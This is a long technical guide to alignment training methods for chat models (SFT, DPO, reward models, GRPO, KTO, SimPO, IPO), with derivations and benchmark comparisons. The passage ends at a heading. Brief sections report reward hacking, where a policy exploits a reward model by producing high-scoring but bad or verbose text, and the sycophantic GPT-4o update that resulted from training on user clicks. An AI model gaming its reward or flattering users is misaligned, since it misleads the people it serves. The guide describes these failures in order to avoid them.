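# Choosing an alignment training method for production chat systems

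## The three choices in training a chat model

Alignment training is the stage of building a chat model in which developers train it to give, more often, responses that people prefer or that a check confirms are correct. It comes late, after the model has been trained on an enormous amount of text and can hold a basic conversation. Developers can use several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO) and a family of reinforcement learning methods, but they disagree about which to use first and when to switch.

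A general assistant's traffic might be 60% conversation and writing, 25% code and 15% math. Writing a condolence letter and finding the roots of an equation require different things from training, because a few lines of software can check the roots but nobody can compute whether the letter is right. The team has to produce one model that does both.

### From pretraining to release

A chat assistant starts as a base model, which is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The base model has broad knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert shows this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida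 and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model Lambert helped build, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that difference. The team collects prompts with good responses written by people or stronger models, then trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers usually leave the user's words out of the error they minimise, so the model is trained to produce only the responses. A narrow application can manage with 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 2.2 million for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

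SFT needs someone to write the responses that the model imitates, but for many requests it is easier to judge a response than to write one. Most readers, for example, can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Preference training uses such judgments in the form of preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other says only that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, marks the first as better. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 260,000 such pairs after SFT.

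Before release, the team tests the candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT: evaluations on stored datasets, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and finally an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new model while the others keep the old one.

### Turning preferences into a score

A label records only which of two responses was preferred, but many training methods need a score for each response on its own. A reward model provides that score. Developers usually build one by adding a single numerical output to a language model and training it on preference pairs until it tends to score the preferred response in each pair higher.

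The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* gives the form that reward models use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose the reward model gives the good explanation of the blue sky 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the good one is about 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose the good explanation,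 the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the annotator chose the vague one, the loss is 1.70 and training pulls the two scores together much more strongly.

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, and *Lecture 8* of the same course lists what it leaves out. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complex material (A over B, B over C and C over A). Preferences also have several dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one. For the assistant, this matters most in the 60% of traffic that is conversation and writing, where some readers find a reply warm and others find the same reply padded.

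### Why training penalises distance

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every response it might give. A rollout is a response that the policy generates during training for scoring. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes one round of the classic procedure. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a second model computes how likely it would have been to give the same responses. An update then makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

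That second model is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, though some teams update it periodically. It guards against a weakness in the reward model, which was trained on only certain kinds of response and scores unfamiliar ones unreliably. A policy trained to maximize the score will eventually produce high-scoring but bad text, which researchers call reward hacking. In a simple example from a Georgia Tech lecture on post-training, a reward model that overvalues length makes the policy needlessly verbose.

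Training therefore maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. If the policy makes a response three times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 1.1, so with β at 0.1 the response must score 0.11 higher to offset the penalty. The penalty does not correct the reward model's faults, but it discourages the policy from exploiting them.

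*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty from its reinforcement learning stage to allow freer updates, and reports that training did not become unstable or over-optimise the reward. The setting was favourable because most of the roughly 172,000 prompts in that stage for the Instruct models were math, code and precise instructions, where software checks the response. The other 29% or so were general chat, which a judge model scored. A team that draws most of its reward from a learned model has weaker grounds for dropping the penalty.

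### Loss, age of responses and source of reward

Each common name for a training method covers several decisions. "DPO" usually means a particular loss applied to responses collected beforehand, with labels from people or a judge model. "RLHF", reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means reinforcement learning on new responses with a reward model. Lambert's comparison of methods follows this usage and lists a fixed dataset as a property of DPO. This is a fair description of common practice, but a team choosing a method does better to make each decision separately.

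The loss is the rule that converts labels or scores into changes in the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs with a classification loss. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The age of a response is how far the policy has moved since the response was generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it with one number, *s*, which is how many updates the policy goes through before the copy that generates responses is updated to match it. At *s* = 1, training is online, and every update uses responses from the current policy. If the copy is never updated, training is offline. Their semi-online runs use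 values of 5, 10 and 100. Offline responses can also come from other models. For the thinking models in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response in each pair from Qwen 3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instead stores the SFT model's own attempts at each task and pairs the two best with the two worst.

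The source of the reward is whatever decides that one response is better than another: people, a reward model or other AI judge, or an automatic check such as a matching answer or a passing test (a verifiable reward). This choice can go wrong by itself, and changing the loss doesn't change the signal being optimised. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, along with several other changes. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In the company's early assessment, the combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the clicks probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

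Teams can combine these choices in ways that the usual method names don't show. For example, a team could try to improve the assistant's math by using DPO on fresh responses with a checker as the judge, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. The loss is ordinary DPO, but no person labels the responses. Instead, the current policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program called Math-Verify compares each final answer with the known one. The training step then takes a random correct solution as the better response and a random incorrect one as the worse. It skips the problem if the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, because they can't form a pair.

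To train the assistant's conversation, the same team could run GRPO, a method best known for its use in math, with scores from a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this too, on prompts from real ChatGPT users. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another combination, in which a reward model ranks newly generated responses and DPO trains the chat model on the highest and lowest ranked.

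| Training run | Loss | Age of responses | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, preference stage for thinking models | DPO | Offline, from two other models | A fixed rule: the larger model's response wins |
| *OffSeeker* | DPO | Offline, from the SFT model | Evaluation scores |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, math | DPO | Offline, semi-online or online | Answer checker |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | GRPO | Online | Reward model |
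| Ettinger and colleagues, code in the reinforcement learning stage | Variant of GRPO | Close to online | Test cases |

Separating the choices also shows which of them affects performance most. On Math500, a set of 500 math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that solved 47.4%. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, online DPO to 58.7% and online GRPO to 58.1%. Using fresh responses with DPO therefore added five points, while switching the loss from DPO to GRPO made a difference of 0.6 points, which is smaller than the standard error. The two losses differed more on chat, but each did better on one of the two benchmarks when GPT-4o was the judge. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to others.

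Some combinations remain awkward. GRPO's justification assumes that responses come from the current policy or one very close to it, so Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only online. People cannot label new responses at every update of a long run, so online training normally relies on a reward model, a judge or a check. A check works only if the response contains something it can verify. No test suite can grade an explanation of a piece of code, for example, although requests for such explanations are part of the 25% of the assistant's traffic that involves code.

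### Three views of how to proceed

One view is that a team should start offline, with SFT and then DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, and add more complex methods only when that stops helping. Another is that the policy should train on responses it has just produced, because old responses don't show the mistakes it makes now. A third is that the reward should depend on the type of request users send, with automatic checks for code and math and learned preferences for conversation.

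Many teams use all three in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues went from SFT to DPO on pre-written pairs and then to reinforcement learning on new responses, with an answer checker for math, test cases for code and a judge model for chat. The recipes that Lambert and Timbers (2026) compare in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* differ widely on when to move from one method to the next. Meta trained Llama 3 through six rounds of data selection, SFT and DPO, without online reinforcement learning. DeepSeek centred R1's training on large-scale reinforcement learning and skipped SFT for the experimental R1-Zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that well-tuned reinforcement learning on new responses can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. *OffSeeker* uses stored data even for long research tasks, arguing that online training costs too much for them.

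## Starting with a fixed set of preference pairs

Offline DPO is the simplest step beyond SFT. The team collects prompts with a chosen and a rejected response for each, then trains on them in one run that looks much like SFT. The policy generates no rollouts during training, so the team does not need generation servers, a reward model or a checker. The reference model is frozen, so the team can compute its probabilities for all the responses once, before training starts.

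A fixed dataset also makes faults easier to trace. If the assistant starts ending every reply with a question, an engineer can search the chosen responses for that pattern, remove those pairs and repeat the run with everything else unchanged. Online training is harder to debug because the policy generates its own training data, so a change early in the run alters all later responses.

Repeated runs still differ a little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods over about 240 runs. When Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model using DPO with two random seeds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Two seeds give only a rough estimate, but a team would be wise to run its DPO baseline several times before crediting a new method with a gain of one or two points.

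The gains from this stage can be large. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model that Ettinger and colleagues trained, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat replies, from 21.8 to 43.3. It also raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 65.1% to 79.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH to 87.3%, but AlpacaEval 2 fell to 40.9. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the score fell slightly with DPO, from 20.0% to 18.8%, then rose to 29.5% after reinforcement learning. On these figures, the assistant could get most of its improvement in conversation and writing from stored pairs, but would need something else for code.

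Reinforcement learning also reached a higher score when it followed DPO. On the 7-billion-parameter thinking model, Ettinger and colleagues measured an average of 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning alone, 72.7 after adding DPO alone and 74.1 after adding DPO and then reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the gap between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone may be noise. The best argument for moving beyond a fixed set of preference pairs is the five-point advantage in math that Lanchantin and colleagues found for fresh responses.

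### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the objective described earlier, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by *e* raised to the score divided by β, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

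$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor. No other policy does better than π\* because the objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*.

The formula also shows how much β matters. The two explanations of the blue sky had scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good explanation over the vague one by about 4.5 at β = 1, and by about 3.3 million at β = 0.1. A β of 0.1 is common in DPO, and it allows the policy to move far from the reference model if the scores differ enough.

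Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it sums over every possible response. Reinforcement learning works around this by sampling responses and adjusting the policy a little at a time. DPO avoids the sum by solving the equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference methods, treats this rearrangement as the central idea of DPO. The rearrangement means that any policy implies a set of scores. If a policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does, the response's implied score is higher.

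The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice gives the DPO loss, with *y<sub>w</sub>* as the chosen response and *y<sub>l</sub>* as the rejected one:

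$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the quantity inside the brackets is the margin. This loss is the reward model's loss from the previous section with the policy's own log-ratios in place of learned scores, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It also has the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry model.

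### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. That makes the margin zero and the loss 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the good explanation by 2 and lowers that of the vague one by 3. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.474. The good explanation is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and the vague one is a twentieth as likely.

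Suppose instead that both log-probabilities fall, the good explanation's by 4 and the vague one's by 9. The difference is still 5, so the margin and loss are still 0.5 and 0.474. But the good explanation now has about 1/55 of its original probability. A team couldn't tell the two cases apart from the loss curve. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, the probability the pair lost has gone to other responses, which the dataset doesn't label.

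The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as the same explanation in different words. To show that it can also do harm, they trained three small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

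This happens because a language model picks a word by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a stored vector for every word, giving similar vectors a high probability. Training on this pair pushes the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The two words have much in common, so the subtraction removes most of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction can point towards quite different words, including "Yes".

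Training on longer responses can fail in the same way. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They generated two responses to each request from the model itself, used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not, and trained with DPO to prefer refusals. The model already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. Because so many of the rejected responses were refusals, training lowered the probability of refusing in general.

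The responses in this experiment came from the model being trained, so generating fresh responses from the model does not remove the problem. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, a DPO variant with a different loss. They note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. A team should worry more when the two responses in many of its pairs do the same thing, such as politely refusing.

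The remedy that worked best was to remove such pairs. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, which gives a total *H*<sup>+</sup> for the chosen response and *H*<sup>−</sup> for the rejected one. They then compute

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A high CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score means the model represents the two responses in a pair alike. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training. On UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, training on groups of pairs with higher scores lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses more, while training on groups with low scores raised it. Edit distance, which measures how much the text differs, did not predict the effect.

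In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusals go up instead of down. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. A team with varied chat data is unlikely to need such a drastic cut.

Another remedy is to add an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. With a weight of 0.01 on the chosen response's log-probability, the worked case in which both responses became less likely would have a loss 0.06 higher than the case in which the good one became more likely. The SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement from filtering. For the assistant, much of the risk can be avoided by pairing a refusal with a response that complies on unsafe requests, and leaving out pairs of two refusals.

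### Building pairs from a contrast

The usual way to build good pairs is to start with good responses. For Tülu 3, an earlier model, the team that built Olmo 3 took 271,000 prompts, collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. The judging alone cost about $10,000. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen responses had to be that good. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but replaced the pairs. Instead of using a judge, they always chose the response from Qwen 2.5 3B over the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

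The starting model averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. DPO raised this to 63.4 with the new pairs and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data. The trained model scored well above the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses, which averaged only 57.5. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the two responses in each pair. Choosing the larger model's response was a rough substitute for using a judge, but GPT-4o agreed with the choice on 80.5% of the pairs.

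A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings moved the average toward three, to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. In the first DPO run, the model had learned to use more headings and went far beyond the number in any training example.

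The same experiment also points to a risk, because DPO will extend any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not the team intended it. If the larger model writes longer replies or apologises more, the assistant may learn to do so to excess.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier. Both weak teachers make errors, but moving the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one moves it, on balance, towards the correct classifier. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's, so they do little damage if training stops early enough. A linear classifier is much simpler than a chat model, and the proof explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

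Ettinger and colleagues used the idea for Olmo 3 with a much wider gap. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2 on a set of reasoning benchmarks, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, averaged 35.1. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model scored 70.3 after SFT. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered its score to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard math competition, rose from 58.8% to 66.3%, but instruction following on the IFEval benchmark fell by 4.5 points.

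Oddly, imitating a stronger model made this one worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen better material during SFT, so it had nothing to gain from copying the new responses. Those responses could still be useful as one side of a preference pair.

For the Instruct model, the same team compared several sources of preference pairs. They first updated an older procedure with a better judge and newer, stronger models to write the responses, but the new data did no better than the old. This was probably because nearly all the responses were now good, which left little difference between chosen and rejected. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the lowest-scored response fixed this.

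| Preference data for an Olmo 3 7B development model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Large over small, combined with judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages, because one benchmark accounts for most of the final increase in the average. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 49.5 to 66.9 when they combined the sources. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat the large-over-small pairs by about one point on average, mainly on instruction following and chat. That is still a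 good reason to include judged pairs when training an assistant meant mostly for conversation.

The quality of the responses matters as well as the contrast between them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, while the rejected ones may matter little. If so, a wide gap helps mainly because picking the best of many responses also improves the chosen one. In the Olmo 3 comparison, however, lowering the quality of only the rejected responses brought a gain of 1.1 points, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that their quality doesn't matter at all. Geng and colleagues did find that the chosen responses need a minimum quality. When these came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the one being trained, the average score was only 59.3.

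Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues also found that results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than it had been before DPO. The log-probabilities of both responses fell in those runs, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were better than the model's own, so training was suppressing better behaviour.

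Researchers still disagree about how far apart the two responses in a pair should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that maximises the gap and another that prefers minimal differences. It instead derives an ideal distribution for the rejected responses, which should over-represent whatever the current model does that the target model would not. A team cannot apply the formula directly because it requires knowing the target model in advance, but it can still use the principle. To train an assistant to stop padding emails, for example, the team would choose rejected emails that are padded but otherwise competent.

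The results so far support using pairs in which the chosen response is at least as good as the assistant's current ones and the rejected response is clearly worse in a way that matters. They also support checking what else differs between the two responses.

### A recipe for the first run

The assistant's traffic is a sensible first guide for choosing prompts, but it should not be the only one. Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more code prompts to the preference data made code benchmarks worse, apparently because the contrast in those pairs did not teach the skill being tested. They began with 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly across prompt types, measured the effect of removing or increasing each type, and then compared nine hand-made mixes, which beat the even sample.

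For most prompts, the team can generate the chosen response with a strong model whose licence permits this and the rejected one with a much smaller model from the same family. It can then add pairs in which a judge picks the best and worst responses from a pool that includes weak models' responses. Human labels are expensive, so they are best kept for matters a general judge has no information about, such as the company's tone. In multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues let the two responses differ only in the last turn, so that the label clearly refers to that turn.

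The chosen responses need cleaning. Qwen may identify itself as Qwen in a response, and the assistant will learn to do the same. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses for this kind of error but left the rejected ones alone, since a mistake there may provide a useful contrast. They also removed any prompt that matched at least half of the eight-token sequences in a question from their test sets.

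Length is worth filtering separately. In a fifth of the large-over-small pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Scores on math benchmarks fell, because long working helps with math, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one. After reinforcement learning, the concise version also scored better.

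The number of pairs needs tuning because adding more can lower some scores. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME kept rising past that point. The final run for the 7-billion-parameter thinking model used 150,000 pairs, compared with 260,000 for the Instruct model. A team could prepare 100,000 pairs and compare training runs on 25,000, 50,000 and all of them before paying for more.

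The SFT stage before DPO can be fairly small. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on different fractions of about 208,000 SFT examples and then applied preference training. With 5% to 10% of the examples, most methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full set. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, so this may not hold for code or math.

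Learning rate matters more than most other settings. For models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues searched four values from 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and at least six values of β. Ettinger and colleagues chose 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model but 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, more than ten times lower, for the thinking model. A reasonable first search tries Gorbatovski's four learning rates with β at 0.1, one pass through the data and a batch size of 128. The next step is to try other values of β at the best learning rate.

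Olmo 3 uses a β of 5, but in a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. This is equivalent to a β of 0.01 in the standard loss for a 500-token response, and 0.1 for a 50-token response. Copying the value of 5 into the standard loss would leave the model almost unchanged.

During the run, the team should plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, because the loss and the margin don't show how each one changes. It should also generate replies to a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals and read some of the replies.

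| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fall, and replies get worse | Harmful displacement | Remove pairs that are too alike, or add an SFT term |
| Replies grow longer without becoming more useful | Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones | Tighten the length filter, or normalise by length |
| Test scores peak and then drop while the loss keeps falling | Too much training on these pairs | Use an earlier checkpoint, fewer pairs or a lower learning rate |
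| The model refuses fewer unsafe requests | Many pairs contain two refusals | Pair refusals with responses that comply |

Ettinger and colleagues chose their final checkpoints using test scores, response length and informal sessions in which people tried the model. More than once, including for the concise version, they gave what they learned in these sessions priority over the scores.

### When another loss fits better

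Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, and most of the papers that introduce them report an improvement. The improvements tend to shrink when someone tunes every method equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods this way, on instruction following and math with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and concluded that the others "perform similarly or worse than DPO". The difference that mattered was that losses that compare the two responses with each other, as DPO does, did better than losses that raise or lower the probability of each one separately.

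Li reached a similar result with weaker evidence. None of 19 alternatives beat DPO by a statistically significant amount on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But Li used the same learning rate for all of them, so some may have lost because that rate did not suit them. Li also discovered after the experiments that a software error had removed the variation that different random seeds should produce. Rerunning five methods with the error fixed gave the same rankings, but the significance tests for the full set may rest on fewer independent runs than they appear to.

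The ranking also changed with model size. Among the main methods, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% against 49.1% for DPO, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9%. These comparisons favour DPO as a default, but they do not rule out that some teams could do better with another method, and there are three situations that give a specific reason to try one.

**Feedback without pairs.** Suppose users leave 50,000 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down clicks, all on different prompts. DPO cannot use them because no prompt has two responses to compare. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can, since it needs only a good or bad label for each response. It compares the response's log-ratio with a baseline and makes the response more or less likely depending on its label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for this kind of production feedback and for data where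 one label is far more common than the other. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a competing loss, notes that KTO adds a setting to tune.

KTO can train on users' clicks, but it doesn't make them more reliable, and OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy shows that training on clicks can reward flattery. A team could also generate a better alternative to each of the 5,000 disliked replies and use DPO. The rejected response in each pair would then be a real failure from the assistant's own traffic.

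KTO may also help when the two responses in a pair are almost identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes pairs of tool calls (requests from a model to another program) that differ in a single parameter value. The paper attributes DPO's failure on its data to this similarity. DPO's update is the difference between the updates for the two responses, so the identical text before the changed value cancels, and only the changed value and the text after it contribute. KTO scores each response separately, so the shared text does not cancel within a pair.

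**Replies that are too long.** The ordinary DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. If every token becomes 1% more likely, a response of 500 tokens gains about 5 and one of 100 tokens gains about 1. Long chosen responses therefore offer an easy way to increase the margin. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the average per token instead, drops the reference model, and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount γ:

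$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here *a<sub>w</sub>* and *a<sub>l</sub>* are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The choice of β and γ matters a great deal. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the tokens of the chosen response would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as those of the rejected one to overcome γ. SimPO's poor result on the small model may be due more to these settings than to the method, although it won on the larger model with the same settings.

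SimPO drops the reference model, which also removes the main restraint on how far the policy can move, so *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns against training it to convergence. Geng and colleagues found that delta learning works with SimPO too.

The length-normalised DPO loss in Olmo 3 is a safer first choice because it keeps the reference model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper about updating a model's factual knowledge, offers some support for normalising in general. On questions about long articles, a length-normalised loss called SamPO scored 57.3%, against 54.6% for ordinary DPO and 54.5% for KTO. These scores come from one run of each method at one learning rate. Filtering the pairs by length comes before either change, since no loss will make the assistant concise if the chosen responses are padded.

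**Labels that are nearly certain.** If annotators always prefer one response, Bradley-Terry puts its probability of winning at 1, which the logistic function reaches only when the margin is infinite. DPO then keeps pushing the two responses apart, more and more weakly but without a stopping point. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives it one by using a squared loss with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

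Here Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, as in DPO. With β at 0.1, the target difference is 5. The worked example had exactly this difference, so IPO would stop there, while DPO, with a loss of 0.474, would keep increasing it. IPO would also stop in the case where both responses became less likely, which fits the finding that it does not prevent displacement. Pairs made by a fixed rule, such as preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one, are the natural place to try IPO.

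The evidence for IPO in practice is mixed. In the runs reported by *Style-Debiased DPO*, IPO reached 55.7% at its best checkpoint but fell to 46.0% by the end, a far larger decline than DPO's. Those runs used a common software version of IPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. In that version, a β of 0.1 sets a target difference of 5 per token, a much larger change than 5 over the whole response. Anyone trying IPO should check which version their software uses before choosing β, and save checkpoints throughout the run.

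## Training on responses the model has just produced

A fixed set of preference pairs records the mistakes that some model made before training began. Suppose a team wants the assistant to stop padding its emails, and the rejected emails in its dataset all open with several lines of pleasantries. After a few hundred updates the assistant no longer writes such openings, so further training on those pairs does little to improve it. But it may have started to leave out details the recipient needs. No stored pair contains that fault, so the DPO loss doesn't directly penalize it. If the partly trained assistant wrote new emails, a reward model or an annotator could mark the incomplete ones as worse.

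Researchers were already debating this weakness in 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses in which DPO can minimise its loss while putting 90% of the probability on a response that the reference model never produces. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online training generally beat offline training on four preference datasets at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same preference data for DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. PPO did better on average, gaining 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but losing 2.5 in truthfulness.

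In the three-response example, the DPO loss compares only the first two responses, so the third can gain any amount of probability without increasing the loss. Training the policy on its own fresh responses can correct this, because the policy would soon produce the third response and a reward model could then give that response a low score.

Online training doesn't need live users, and the prompts can still come from a file.

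### From iterative to online DPO

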